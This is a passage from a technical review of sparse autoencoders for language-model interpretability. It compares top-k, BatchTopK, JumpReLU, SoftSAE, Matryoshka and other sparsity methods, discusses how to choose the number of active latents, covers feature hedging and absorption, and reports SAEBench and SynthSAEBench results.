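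Both variants preserved GPT-2 small's performance better than top-k at equal sparsity, and Feature Choice left no dead latents. But its rule nearly guarantees the absence of dead latents, because each latent has to fill its quota whether or not any token in the batch has the property it represents. This moves the padding from simple tokens to rare latents. With 6,144 latents and the published settings, even the rarest latent would activate on about one token in 840. If its property occurs once in 100,000 tokens, more than a hundred of its activations during training would be spurious for each real one.

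### Predicting k from the input

*SoftSAE* raises a different objection, which applies to BatchTopK too. It calls the variation under a shared threshold largely incidental, because several strong activations on one input may be redundant or noisy and needn't represent several distinct things. Its alternative is a small network that reads the activation vector and predicts how many latents to use:

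$$\hat k = k_{\max}\cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(g(x)\big),$$

where $k_{\max}$ is twice the intended average. The network $g$ has one hidden layer as wide as the dictionary, and its first layer starts as a copy of the encoder's weights.

During most of training, SoftSAE uses a soft selection, whose weights add up to $\hat k$. The prediction can therefore be a fraction such as 37.4, and the gradient of the reconstruction error shows whether a slightly larger $\hat k$ would have helped. On its own, this would push $\hat k$ towards its maximum, so the loss also contains

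$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\Big(1 + e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat k]-k)}\Big),\qquad \beta = 5.$$

This is a smooth version of a penalty that starts when the average exceeds k. Its slope is 0.5 when the average is exactly k, 0.99 one latent above and 0.007 one latent below. The penalty depends only on the average, so it doesn't discourage variation between inputs.

Soft selection can give a latent a tiny but nonzero weight, so information can still reach the decoder through latents that are supposed to be off. For the last 10,000 of about 146,000 training steps on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers therefore froze the predictor, rounded $\hat k$ and used ordinary top-k selection.

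The predictions look sensible. The ImageNet pictures with the lowest $\hat k$ mostly showed a single object on a plain background, very often a bird, while those with the highest mostly contained writing or several objects. Sentences that take more context and background knowledge to understand also had a higher $\hat k$. Covering parts of complex pictures with black rectangles lowered the prediction. Blurring the same content or painting over it to match the background lowered it further, probably because the rectangles added sharp edges of their own. These are illustrative examples, however, and the paper doesn't correlate $\hat k$ with an independent measure of complexity.

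The benefits on Gemma 2 2B are mixed. In the table, lower absorption is better because it means specific latents replace general ones less often.

| Intended k | Method | Active latents | Explained variance | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Top-k | 40.0 | 0.857 | 0.275 |
| 40 | BatchTopK | 38.3 | 0.857 | 0.267 |
| 40 | SoftSAE | 36.7 | 0.846 | 0.226 |
| 80 | Top-k | 80.0 | 0.882 | 0.159 |
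| 80 | BatchTopK | 75.6 | 0.882 | 0.116 |
| 80 | SoftSAE | 74.4 | 0.874 | 0.093 |
| 320 | Top-k | 320.0 | 0.927 | 0.048 |
| 320 | BatchTopK | 302.3 | 0.928 | 0.072 |
| 320 | SoftSAE | 302.4 | 0.920 | 0.029 |

The last two rows have almost identical average counts, but the shared threshold reconstructs better than the predicted count. We would expect the opposite if the predictor were good at finding the inputs that need more latents. SoftSAE also reconstructed slightly worse than BatchTopK on CLIP embeddings.

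SoftSAE's advantage is in absorption, where it had a lower rate than both top-k and BatchTopK at every intended count except 20. The experiments don't separate the effect of the varying count from that of the soft selection. On a test of removing one concept without disturbing others, SoftSAE was well ahead at an intended count of 320 (0.250, against 0.174 for top-k and 0.062 for BatchTopK) but behind both at 80.

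Training on Gemma took about six hours instead of two and a half. The predictor adds roughly as many weights as the encoder has, and the soft selection becomes a bottleneck for dictionaries of around 65,000 latents, which are common.

### Complexity or activation strength?

With a shared threshold, the number of active units can change with an input's strength even when its content stays the same. In the earlier example, the second input had four active components, all between 0.9 and 1.2. Halving every component leaves the same four properties in the same proportions, but none reaches 0.9, so the count falls from four to zero. A per-input budget would keep the same units active after this rescaling.

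The predictor in SoftSAE has the same problem. It is trained to minimise squared error for a given average number of active latents, and when the latents' directions are perpendicular, the best way to do that is a shared threshold. Doubling an activation vector quadruples the error that each latent removes, so training favours assigning more latents to longer vectors. The predictor could do better than a threshold where directions overlap and strong activations are redundant, which is the case the paper describes, but the reconstruction results give no evidence that it does.

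All rules that keep the largest values rely on the assumption that larger activations matter more. Ayonrinde states this assumption explicitly and admits that a weak activation can be crucial in some contexts. Giving each latent its own threshold, as JumpReLU does, relaxes the assumption somewhat, because a latent whose values are always small then has to exceed only that threshold.

Scaling all activation vectors to the same length before training, as Ayonrinde and Gao et al. do, removes differences in overall strength but can make complex inputs look simple. Suppose a vector of length one consists of equal, perpendicular components. If there are four components, each has the value 0.5; if there are 25, each has 0.2; and if there are 100, each has 0.1. A threshold of 0.15 keeps every component in the first two cases and none in the third. Real inputs have components of very unequal size,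 so the count won't drop to zero like this, but components are still weaker on average when more of them share a fixed length.

Lee and colleagues deliberately make the number of active latents depend on activation strength. Their top-AFA rule adds latents from the strongest down until the length (Euclidean norm) of the activation vector is as close as possible to that of the input vector. They justify this with a bound on how far the two lengths can differ when the latents' directions are nearly perpendicular. The bound is useful only if the largest overlap between directions, multiplied by the number of latents minus one, is below 1. Their SAEs have 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions, where some pair must overlap by at least about 0.035, so the product is at least 429, too large for the bound to be useful.

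Even if the lengths matched exactly, they wouldn't give the number of features. Lee and colleagues note that the squared length equals the count if every activation is 0 or 1. But a single activation of 10 has the same squared length as a hundred activations of 1. In their experiments, top-AFA had its lowest errors with about 2,000 active latents, well above the 768 dimensions of the space. With 315 active latents on layer 6, its error was 0.132, twice that of plain top-k with 32 active latents.

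In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) define complexity independently of activations. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate passages of text from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the entries of the activation vector, to predict the rating. On Pythia 70M, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. A sigmoid curve converts the predicted rating into k, the number of active units, which ranges from 20 to 320.

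These SAEs give complex passages more latents by design. They also had lower reconstruction errors than seven other kinds of SAE, including BatchTopK, at similar sparsity, which is some evidence that complexity is a useful guide to k. But Yao and colleagues trained on only the last token of each of 250,000 passages, or about 15 vectors for each of the 16,384 latents, so the result may not carry over to normal training. None of the seven baselines assigned the same range of k at random, which would have helped show whether complexity matters. Because the probe takes the activation vector as input, its output may also depend partly on the vector's length.

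Artificial activations with known features, like those in SynthSAEBench, would allow a cleaner test, because a researcher could vary the number of features and their strength independently and see which one the number of active units follows. On real text, one could group tokens by the length of their activation vectors and shuffle the predicted values of k within each group. This would preserve the average count, the spread and the relation to length. If the reconstruction error hardly changed, the predictor would have learned little beyond activation strength.

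## How many units should be active, and can training find the number?

Even if the number of active latents can vary between inputs, the average, L0, still has to be set somehow. Researchers have usually treated it as a free choice. They train SAEs at several values of L0, plot reconstruction error against L0, and pick a point with tolerable error and few enough active latents to inspect. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the right L0 is the number of features present in an average input, and that an SAE trained at any other value learns wrong decoder directions. If so, lowering L0 changes the directions used to describe an input as well as reducing how many are used.

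### A budget slightly too small

Their smallest test uses artificial activations built from five features whose directions are perpendicular in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 finds all five features exactly.

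With an L0 of 1.8, training moved the SAE away from the correct solution, even though it had started there. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a positive component of feature 0, but no components of one another's features. The component was negative when the correlation was −0.4, and there was no mixing when the correlation was zero. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

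The negative components are the more worrying ones for language, where most concepts rarely occur together. The paper's hypothetical example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter. Adding this latent's direction to a model's activations to steer it towards poetry would also subtract Harry Potter, and a negative amount of Harry Potter may not correspond to anything the model ever represents.

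The decoder's offset probably explains why the mixing has the same sign as the correlation. At an L0 of 1.8, a tenth of the feature activations are left out, and leaving out feature 0 adds the least error because the other four features help to predict it. The offset adds the same vector to every reconstruction, so it can make up for the average amount of feature 0 that is missing. If the correlation is positive, feature 0 is present more often than average when latent 1 is active, so more of it is missing than the offset supplies. Adding a little of feature 0 to latent 1's direction then lowers the error. If the correlation is negative, the offset supplies too much of feature 0 when latent 1 is active, and subtracting a little of it from latent 1's direction lowers the error.

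Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that if a budget sometimes excludes a feature that is present, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error. The proof covers SAEs without offsets, where the pull is always towards a positive component, so it doesn't explain the negative components.

### Hedging and absorption

An example from their proof has two perpendicular features of strength 1 and a budget of one active latent. The first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. The first two rows of the table come from their calculation, and the third follows from the same setup if the second latent can move too.

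| Directions of the two latents | Error, first feature alone | Error, both features | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature; second feature | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 60:40 mixture of the two; second feature | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| First feature; sum of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows feature hedging, and the third shows feature absorption, in which the first latent stays off whenever the second feature is present. Judging by that latent's activations, the first feature then seems to be absent from half of the inputs that contain it.

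*A is for Absorption* found this pattern in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. One latent activated on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's direction overlapped with the first-letter direction only about a fifth as much as the S latent's did, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Switching off the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After the researchers removed the first-letter component from the latent's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

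Chanin and colleagues note that hedging gets worse with fewer latents in the dictionary, because more features lack a latent of their own, while absorption gets worse with more latents, because specific latents can fire in place of general ones. When L0 is too low, the limit on active latents leaves some features out, and the squared error rewards mixing them into the latents that are active. A low L0 also seems to encourage absorption, which fell steadily as k rose in the SoftSAE experiments with plain top-k SAEs.

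An L1 penalty can prevent some hedging that can occur under a fixed budget. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single latent on two features. The second feature was present in 20% of inputs that contained the first and 10% of inputs that didn't. With an L1 coefficient of 0.001, the latent mixed the two features. With a coefficient of 0.1, it represented only the first, because a mixed latent also activates when the second feature occurs alone, which increases the penalty. A stronger penalty didn't help when the second feature occurred only with the first, or when the two were anti-correlated, since mixing then causes no extra activations.

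To measure hedging in language models, they trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, added 64 latents and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent should move along the new one's direction. They compared this movement with movement along random directions. Hedging fell sharply as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero, and it was greater in BatchTopK SAEs than in L1 SAEs. Varying L0 from about 5 to 200 had only a minor effect. The test adds latents without allowing more of them to be active, so it could miss most of the mixing that a low L0 causes, and its result need not contradict the later paper.

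### Lower error from a worse dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger test has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random positive and negative correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 11, an SAE with 50 latents finds every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixes several features, yet the SAE's squared error is 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. The trained SAE has a lower error than the correct dictionary at every L0 below the true one. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a companion post, shows that even at an L0 of 1, where the trained latents have almost no relation to the features, they still reconstruct better than the correct dictionary.

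An L0 that is too high does less damage than one that is too low. At an L0 of 18, many of the 50 latents were still correct. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a LessWrong post, used a similar model with 20 features and found that a high L0 mainly spoiled the latents for rare features, while a low L0 mainly spoiled those for common ones. When the budget is too large, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly, so nothing pushes training towards the correct one or away from it.

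Most published comparisons of sparsity rules, including the one in which BatchTopK beat top-k by a few percent, measure reconstruction at equal L0. If a language model's activations typically contain more features than these SAEs have active latents, some of a rule's measured advantage could come from mixing features more effectively. The toy results don't show that this has happened, but given those results, a small gain in reconstruction is poor evidence of better features.

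### Detecting mixed latents

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain a component of the same feature, their directions overlap. Their main measure is the average absolute cosine between all pairs of the $h$ decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)| .$$

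If two otherwise perpendicular latents each contain a component of 0.3 of the same feature, their cosine is 0.09. In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near 11 when the 50 features had only 40 dimensions, which made their directions overlap.

They also project training inputs onto the decoder directions and plot how often each value occurs. A clean direction should give values near zero on most inputs, because its feature is usually absent. A mixed direction also responds, positively or negatively, to the other features it contains, so its values spread out. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the spread around zero was wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and much narrower at 200.

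The pairwise measure is not very sensitive in a real model. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, and two random directions in that space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. If every latent contained a component of size 0.1 along one common feature, the average would rise only to about 0.018. The measure also assumes that the true directions are close to perpendicular. If the model represents related concepts with similar directions, the correct dictionary won't have the lowest overlap.

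### Do language models need about 200 active latents?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ began to rise steeply once L0 fell to about 200. Performance peaked at about the same L0 on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a simple classifier must recognise a property of the text from a handful of latents. Most of the released SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that researchers generally set L0 too low.

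The agreement between two different measures is the best evidence for this value. But on layer 5 of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ has a long, shallow minimum, and its lowest point is not at the bend near 200. The measure rules out an L0 of 10 there but can't distinguish between 200 and considerably higher values. They acknowledge this and recommend using $c_{\text{dec}}$ alongside probing where labelled tasks exist. The gain in probing was also modest. On layer 12, with 16 latents per classifier, the scores they plot range from roughly 0.78 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

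Other tests favour fewer active latents. *A is for Absorption* used single latents to detect first letters in Gemma 2 2B. The best results came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. At a higher L0, the latents missed fewer cases but gave more false alarms. *A is for Absorption* warns against inferring an optimal L0 from these averages because the results vary between letters. The tasks also differ. A higher L0 may suit a classifier with 16 latents better than someone reading a single latent, because the classifier can combine several imperfect latents.

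Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, trained top-k SAEs with 8,192 latents on image embeddings from three vision models. They scored each latent by how similar the pictures that activate it are to one another. The average score fell whenever k rose, from 0.50 at k = 32 to 0.42 at k = 128 for CLIP embeddings of ImageNet pictures, and from 0.35 to 0.16 for a vision transformer trained on labelled pictures. At k = 32, a latent is active on one picture in 256 on average, and at k = 128 on one in 64, so it has to cover a broader group. Narrower groups will tend to score higher on similarity whatever the true count is, so the fall in scores needn't mean that 32 is closer to it.

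### Where a penalty settles

A budget imposes whatever k the researcher chooses, even if it is wrong. The JumpReLU SAEs whose L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients came from the 50-feature model, so their L0 had settled near the true value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see this as a strength of Anthropic's recipe, because a rough guess at the coefficient is enough to find the right number of active units.

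The artificial data probably contribute as much as the recipe to keeping the count stable. Features in this model have an average strength of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so almost every feature that is present has a strength between 0.7 and 1.3. The L0 cutoff is about $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so any $\lambda$ below about 0.49 keeps nearly all real activations, and even a small $\lambda$ removes the weak interference near zero. Hardly any values lie between the interference and the real activations, so the count stays the same as $\lambda$ changes within this range. If strengths ranged continuously down to zero, each increase in $\lambda$ would remove a few more activations and L0 would fall steadily.

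There is little evidence from more realistic data that a penalty leads training to the right number of active units. In SynthSAEBench, where 34 features are present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's controller could steer JumpReLU SAEs to an L0 well below or above that number. On Anthropic's small language models, L0 likewise fell with each increase in the L1 coefficient.

The penalty did have an advantage on Gemma when L0 was too high. On layer 12, JumpReLU and BatchTopK behaved similarly at low L0, but well above 200 the JumpReLU SAEs had less overlap between directions and did much better at probing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is partly because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent. At an L0 of 750, the projections of their BatchTopK SAE were even more concentrated around zero than at 200, but a second group of large values appeared. They take this as a sign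 that the shared threshold was too low for some latents and still too high for others. A JumpReLU SAE can lower some thresholds without changing the rest.

A BatchTopK SAE can partly imitate separate thresholds for each latent through its encoder offsets. With a shared threshold of 1, an offset of −0.5 means that the rest of the pre-activation must exceed 1.5. But the offset also lowers the latent's value by 0.5 whenever it is active, so the SAE can't adjust the cutoff without changing the activation. The offsets of the BatchTopK SAEs varied much more than those of the JumpReLU SAEs, which fits this explanation. However, the two methods also have different training losses, and no experiment gave BatchTopK separate thresholds while keeping everything else the same.

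### Searching for L0 during training

According to the companion post, the only reliable method so far is to train SAEs at a range of L0 values and compare them. Searching within a single run would take less compute, but the search has to start above the right L0 and move down. In the 50-feature model, an SAE whose L0 moved gradually from 20 to 11 learned the correct features, while one that went from 2 to 11 still had many wrong features at the end. This is another reason to lower k during training, as Makhzani and Frey did to keep units from going unused. A penalty whose coefficient rises from zero also approaches the right L0 from above, because many latents are active at first.

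Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to automate the search by minimising $c_{\text{dec}}$. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Training starts with an L0 that is too high.
2. Every 100 steps, the procedure divides the latest change in $c_{\text{dec}}$ by the latest change in L0 to estimate the slope.
3. It shifts the estimate slightly to favour a lower L0, because the curve is nearly flat above the right value.
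4. An optimiser uses the estimate to choose the next L0.

Using the overlap between directions to search for the right L0 (the number of active units) during training worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The overlap is noisy and responds slowly to changes in L0, so the search easily overshoots. If L0 drops too low, even briefly, the damage can last.

A simpler idea is to train with two budgets, one on each side of the true value. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* tests this in a 20-feature model where about five features are present on average. The loss is the reconstruction error at k = 4 plus a multiple of the error at k = 8. Some hedging remained when the two errors had equal weight, but the SAE recovered all the features when the error at k = 8 had 20 times the weight. The Multi-TopK loss of Gao and colleagues has the same form but gives the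 larger budget only an eighth of the weight, so it may not have this benefit. Choosing the two budgets also requires knowing roughly where the true value lies.

Jacquier and colleagues keep the fixed budget and add a penalty on the ratio $\|a\|_1 / \|a\|_2$, applied before the top-k selection, where $a$ holds the activations of latents selected at least once in the batch. The square of this ratio is an effective number of active units. It equals n for n equal values, and 64/34, or about 1.9, for the list (5, 3, 0, 0). Doubling every value leaves the ratio unchanged, so unlike L1, the penalty doesn't reward shrinking all activations together. The penalty made reconstruction less sensitive to changing k after training, though it doesn't determine what k should be. On the vision transformer with k = 32, it raised explained variance on ImageNet from 0.776 to 0.800 and the similarity score from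 0.35 to 0.41.

### Does a real model have a true L0?

Even in artificial data, the best L0 depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the cleanest latents appeared near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present on average. These latents still showed some hedging, because the other 25 features had no latents. In SynthSAEBench, SAEs with a quarter as many latents as features also did well at an L0 of about 25, below the true 34. The value of 200 for a dictionary of 32,768 latents therefore depends on the dictionary's size as well as on Gemma, and a larger dictionary would probably need a higher L0.

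In the comments on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a reader asked about models with an almost endless series of ever rarer and less important features. The reply was that this is a question about dictionary size, and that any one input should still contain few features. That works if each feature is either clearly present or absent. But if the features in an input have strengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, ten of them reach 0.1 and a hundred reach 0.01, so the count depends on the cutoff. A researcher who chooses L0 is then deciding how weak a feature can be before the analysis ignores it.

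Some properties may have no single natural count of active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only features that are straight directions, and they acknowledge that language models represent some concepts as circles. An SAE could describe a point on a circle with two latents that act as coordinates, which adds two to L0, or with one of many latents that each cover a short arc, which adds one.

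## Which method does best in direct comparisons?

Researchers compare two ways of making SAEs sparse at the same L0, because any SAE reconstructs better when more of its latents can be active. The standard plot shows a measure of reconstruction against L0. Each trained SAE is one point, and training one type of SAE at several values of k or λ gives a curve. If one type's error is lower at every L0, it preserves more of the activation vector with the same number of active latents.

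The vertical axis usually shows squared error or explained variance. It can also show loss recovered, which measures how well the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations. On this scale, 1 is the model's normal performance and 0 is its performance with those activations set to zero. Setting them to zero harms the model's predictions so much that even a mediocre SAE scores close to 1. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues scores 0.982, but with its reconstructions GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

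The plot allows a fair comparison only between dictionaries of the same size. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation vector and reconstruct each one perfectly at an L0 of 1, without revealing any structure. Even at equal size, an SAE can lower its error by mixing features, as the previous section explained. The plot therefore shows how well an SAE compresses activations, which is only indirect evidence about its features.

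### Reconstruction at equal sparsity

In 2024, Gao and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small and on models of the GPT-4 family. With 32,768 latents, top-k had a lower squared error than L1 at the same L0, and about the same error as Gated SAEs. Its advantage over L1 grew with dictionary size. With 131,072 latents, GPT-2 small predicted text better from top-k reconstructions than from those of the other methods.

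Later that year, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU SAEs had better reconstruction than Gated SAEs, and equal or slightly better reconstruction than top-k SAEs. Human raters and a language model found randomly chosen latents from the three types about equally interpretable. Top-k and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but there were fewer than 80 of them, less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

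In both papers, the researchers were testing their own method. SAEBench, from 2025, is more neutral. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on the same data in the same order. Four use penalties: L1, Gated, JumpReLU and p-annealing, which starts with an L1 penalty and gradually makes it more like a count of active latents. The other three use budgets: top-k, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK. They trained each type with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at six target L0 values from 20 to 640, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Pythia 160M.

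With 65,000 latents on Gemma and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered, followed by top-k, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and L1. At an L0 between 100 and 500, the first five were nearly level. JumpReLU may have ranked behind top-k because training was short, at 500 million tokens, and the original JumpReLU method responds slowly to its penalty.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, found no difference in reconstruction between a budget (BatchTopK) and an L0 penalty (JumpReLU). At an L0 of 160, both types of SAE explained 85.2% of the variance on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 88.7% on layer 19, and 80.5% on a middle layer of Llama 3 8B. Overall, the evidence is fairly clear that L1 gives worse reconstruction than the newer methods, and that the differences among top-k, BatchTopK and JumpReLU are small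 and depend on the training setup.

### The eight SAEBench measures

SAEBench also tests whether the latents are useful for analysis. The last column shows whether Matryoshka BatchTopK did best among SAEs on Gemma with 65,000 latents and an L0 between about 40 and 200.

| Measure | What it tests | Matryoshka best? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the language model still predicts text well from the reconstructions | No |
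| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent and then predict when it is active | No |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can detect a known concept | Best or close to it |
| Absorption | How often other latents activate in place of the latent for a word's first letter | Yes |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact and leave related facts alone | Yes |
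| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off a few latents removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off the latents for one class leaves the classifiers for other classes intact | Yes |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but not other knowledge | No |

RAVEL copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language spoken there.

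Matryoshka's lead grew with dictionary size, because most other types got worse at separating concepts with larger dictionaries. But it often lost its lead above an L0 of 200, and its advantage in removing spurious correlations disappeared on Pythia 160M.

Karvonen and colleagues say that top-k, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and p-annealing SAEs are often hard to tell apart on these measures. Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs also differed little, by at most 0.032 in single-latent probing accuracy and 0.006 on RAVEL, less than the variation between random seeds.

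L1 did worse than the other types on five measures, including absorption. Its one clear success was in single-latent probing, where large L1 SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best scores of all. The absorption result also shows that a ranking can depend heavily on how well each method was trained. In the first release of SAEBench, L1 SAEs had unusually low absorption. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training recipe, L1 had the highest absorption of any type. They believe the earlier SAEs scored well because so many of their latents were dead.

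### What Matryoshka training adds

Matryoshka training changes the reconstruction loss and can work with either a budget or a penalty. The latents have a fixed order, and training reconstructs the input several times, from successively larger groups of latents starting at the first. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

$$\sum_{m} \Big(\|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda S_m\Big),$$

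where $S_m$ is a sparsity penalty on those latents. With BatchTopK, $S_m$ is zero. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, the groups might contain the first 128, 512, 2,048 and all 4,096. The first 128 latents have to reconstruct every input as well as they can by themselves, so they tend to learn common, general features.

This discourages absorption. Suppose the two perpendicular features of strength 1 from the previous section are "mathematics" and "algebra", with mathematics occurring alone on 40% of inputs and both occurring on another 40%. With two active latents allowed, an ordinary SAE reconstructs everything perfectly whether the mathematics latent stays on when algebra is present or an algebra latent absorbs it. A second reconstruction, from the mathematics latent alone, adds to the loss. On inputs with both features, its error is 1 if that latent stays on, because algebra is missing, and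 2 if it switches off. Averaged over all inputs, the extra loss is 0.4 without absorption and 0.8 with it.

The same extra loss can encourage hedging. If the mathematics latent tilts about 32 degrees towards algebra, the full reconstruction is no longer perfect, but the error of the small reconstruction falls from 0.40 to 0.15 and the total loss falls from 0.40 to 0.26. Each small group of latents behaves like a small dictionary, and hedging is worse in small dictionaries. Matryoshka training therefore probably reduces absorption but adds some hedging, which would also fit its weaker reconstruction.

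Matryoshka BatchTopK and ordinary BatchTopK use the same budget, so the differences between them come from the nested loss. SAEBench combined that loss only with BatchTopK, so it does not show whether a JumpReLU SAE would gain as much from it.

### Artificial data with known features

In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so they can check latents directly against the true features. On average, 34 features are present in each input. The most common feature occurs on about 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%. Two thirds of the features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature (such as a breed of dog) can be present only if its more general parent is. The standard SAE has 4,096 latents, so most features can't have their own latent.

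The comparison used L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka BatchTopK and Matching Pursuit SAEs trained at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each setting. One score pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The other, F1, measures how well a latent detects its best-matching feature, accounting for both misses and false alarms.

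Matryoshka had the best scores on both, despite its poor reconstruction. Its F1 peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for ordinary classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had nearly identical F1 at an L0 of 20 or 25, and were close on the other measures. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the hierarchy deeper and held every method at an L0 of 25, L1 did poorly on all measures, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored between it and the best methods.

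L1 did unexpectedly well in one variant, where the strength of each feature varied a great deal between inputs. It recovered the true directions better than any other method, although F1 fell for all of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why. Feature strengths in real models might vary this widely, so the result weakens any general claim that L1 learns worse directions.

Matching Pursuit is also a fixed-budget method, but it selects its k latents one at a time:

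1. It finds the latent whose direction has the largest component in the input.
2. It subtracts that component from the input.
3. It repeats the search on what is left, until it has made k selections.

Matching Pursuit gave the best reconstruction on SynthSAEBench but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, it explained even more of the variance while its match to the features got worse. They conclude that it exploits accidental overlaps between directions. A rough calculation supports this: the best of 4,096 random directions removes about 5% of the remaining squared length at each step in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536 dimensions. An ordinary encoder can't exploit overlaps this way because it reads all latents from the original input at once. So even a strict budget doesn't ensure that the selected latents represent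 real features.

### Why did plain top-k do so well in another test?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain top-k, but Korznikov and colleagues tested it on the same artificial data, where it was far ahead. They measured feature match as the average cosine between true features and the most similar latents.

| Method | Variance explained, k = 20 | Feature match, k = 20 | Variance explained, k = 100 | Feature match, k = 100 |
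|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

They saw the same pattern on simpler data of their own, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 present at a time. When all features were equally common, top-k recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found close matches for only 3. When some features were much rarer than others, top-k recovered 43% and the other methods recovered 7% to 9%. They suggest that a strict limit on every input makes training less able to find an alternative solution.

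That explanation is surprising, because the strict limit is usually wrong for this data. With equally common features, only about one input in 11 contains exactly 20 of them. The features are also so crowded that if an encoder simply measured the input along each true direction, dozens of absent features would have higher readings than a typical present one. In SynthSAEBench this would almost never happen.

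BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform similarly in both sets of SynthSAEBench results, at least at an L0 of 100. Matryoshka came first in one set and last in the other. The scores are also very different. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's recommended settings give matches of about 0.56 to 0.79, whereas Korznikov and colleagues report 0.322 for BatchTopK at k = 20.

Part of the difference probably comes from dictionary size and scoring method. Korznikov and colleagues don't give their dictionary size for SynthSAEBench, but they took their settings from their own artificial test, where the dictionary had as many latents as there were features. In that test, they compared every true feature with its nearest latent. If they scored SynthSAEBench the same way, an SAE with 4,096 latents that each matched a different feature perfectly would reach only about 0.35, because the other 12,288 features would have no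 matching latent. Their score of 0.825 therefore suggests a much larger dictionary, unless they averaged over latents instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average only over matched pairs, so features without a latent don't lower the score.

The values of L0 differ too. Korznikov and colleagues used 20, which is below the true average of 34, and 100, which is almost three times that average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also adapted the training to the data by adjusting JumpReLU's threshold and bandwidth and giving Matryoshka an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents separately in each group.

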